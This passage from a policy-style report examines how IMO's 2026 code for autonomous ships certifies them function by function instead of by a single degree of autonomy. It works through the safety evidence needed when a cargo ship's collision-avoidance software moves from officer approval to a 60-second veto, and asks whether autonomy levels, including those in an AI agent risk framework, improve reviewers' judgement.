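| Open sea | Running the engine | Software on board | Engineer on board |
| Harbour | Avoiding collisions | Officer on board | Master on board |

No single degree would describe this ship, so the record avoids the Defense Science Board's main objection to levels. The record also lists the weather and waters in which the ship may operate, and the "fallback states" the ship enters when it can no longer stay within those limits.

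The record allocates work more precisely than a degree could, and the Code adds rules about responsibility. Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. A separate document sets the minimum crew, on board or ashore, for each mode. The Code also calls for the people in charge to be always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. That is a demanding standard, given how slowly some drivers resumed control of the Cadillac in Singer and Jenness's experiment. The Code requires "ample time" for people to understand the situation but does not specify how long, so an authority should ask to see that time tested.

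To get a certificate, the owner must show that the ship is as safe as a conventional one is expected to be. The authority reviews the design and a risk assessment, agrees a test plan, and examines the results. Simulations can supplement full-scale tests but cannot replace them. A reviewer can trust the certificate because of this evidence, whatever degree of autonomy the ship might once have been assigned.

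The old degrees of autonomy still appear in paperwork. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice from a ship insurer, warns that some forms now ask owners to declare a "degree of autonomy", which confuses people who run conventional ships. Shipping Australia (2026), an industry body, calls the degrees familiar and easy to repeat, but points out that the Code has moved away from them.

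The Code took effect on July 1, 2026 and applies to cargo ships, but it is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. IMO reports that several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested bringing it into force in 2036 instead. In the meantime, IMO wants to collect evidence from ships that use the Code. The committee ran out of time in May to design a programme for collecting it and left that work for its December 2026 session.

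### Moving one ship up a level

Suppose a coastal cargo ship, already certified under the Code, has software that proposes a new course whenever another vessel comes too close. The ship turns only if the officer on the bridge approves. The owner now wants the ship to turn after 60 seconds unless the officer objects. This change would move the ship from step 5 to step 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, while its hull, sensors and course-planning software would stay the same.

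The ship's safety argument consists of claims, each with its own evidence. Only some of that evidence still holds after the change.

| Claim | Evidence at step 5 | What step 6 requires |
|---|---|---|
| The ship can make the turns | Sea trials | Nothing new |
| The sensors detect other vessels | Tests in the permitted weather and waters | The same results, but perhaps a higher pass mark, since the officer may keep a less careful lookout |
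| The ship does not make unsafe turns | Tests of the software's proposals together with the officer's approval | Tests of how often the proposals are unsafe when nobody has approved them |
| The officer stops a bad turn | Records of proposals the officer refused | Trials of whether a busy or tired officer notices and objects within 60 seconds |
| The ship stays safe if the software fails | The officer steers as usual | Tests of failures during the countdown and halfway through a turn |
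| An intruder cannot steer the ship | The software has no control over the rudder without the officer | Security tests of the new link between software and rudder |

The claim about the officer matters most. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are unsafe. An officer who has to approve each one might catch nine of them, so the ship makes one unsafe turn. If the same officer catches only five during the countdown, the ship makes five unsafe turns, even though the software hasn't changed. If the officer still catches only half, the software would have to make no more than two unsafe proposals per 1,000 to bring the number back to one.

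Proving this would take much more testing. If encounters are independent and typical of real voyages, about 300 proposals with none unsafe would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of unsafe proposals is below 10 per 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 would take about 1,500 proposals, again with none unsafe.

The change could also make the ship safer. If the officer is too busy to answer 20 of the 1,000 proposals, the ship misses up to 20 turns at step 5 that it would make at step 6. In the new argument, the owner therefore has to weigh the extra unsafe turns at step 6 against the turns missed at step 5, not just show that the software works. A reviewer shouldn't assume that the higher step is more dangerous.

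The change would not have affected the ship's classification under IMO's old degrees. The ship has a crew, automated processes and decision support both before and after the change, so it stays at the first degree. Under the Code, when the way a ship operates changes, the owner has to re-evaluate the document that describes its operations and repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, including any effects on other functions. A major modification also requires a new survey of the ship.

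New evidence may be needed even when the level of autonomy stays the same. IMO gives the example of an onshore control centre approved to operate one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the authority may have to review that approval because the operators' attention is now divided, even though the first ship has not changed. A software update or a new list of control centres can also require another survey. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates for AI agents could lapse for much the same reason.

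### Do levels improve reviewers' judgement?

None of these schemes appears to have been shown to improve reviewers' judgement. EASA's classes give applicants and officials a common list of objectives, which should make it harder to overlook one, but this benefit has not been measured. IMO's Code is only five months old. Its detailed record gives a reviewer more to check than a single degree would, though a long form can encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking.

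*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* reports no test with reviewers either, and it acknowledges that different people may score the same agent differently. Its own example of agents that make purchases and payments shows how this can happen. It scores their authority to act as 1, which the rubric reserves for tools that only read or advise. A score of 3, for full authority to carry out transactions, would move the agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

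Such differences matter more because one high score decides the tier. A reviewer might have a 5 percent chance, on each of the twelve dimensions, of wrongly giving a 3 to an agent that deserves no score above 2. If these mistakes are independent, the reviewer has a 46 percent chance of making at least one and putting the agent in the top tier. Placing the agent too high is cautious, but it takes up time the reviewer could have spent on a riskier agent.

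An experiment could test whether levels help. Researchers would write safety arguments for several systems and hide known flaws in them, such as an untested take-over time. All reviewers would get the same evidence, but one group would also get each system's level, a second would get a function-by-function record like IMO's, and a third would get neither. The researchers would then count the flaws each group found, the false alarms it raised, and how often its members agreed. Some of the systems should have a low level and a serious flaw, because reviewers may check a system less carefully when they see "Level 1".

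IMO could collect some of this evidence from real ships. If its reporting form recorded hazards that reviewers had missed and crews later discovered, authorities could learn which parts of the approval process work. The committee had not yet designed the form when it adopted the Code.
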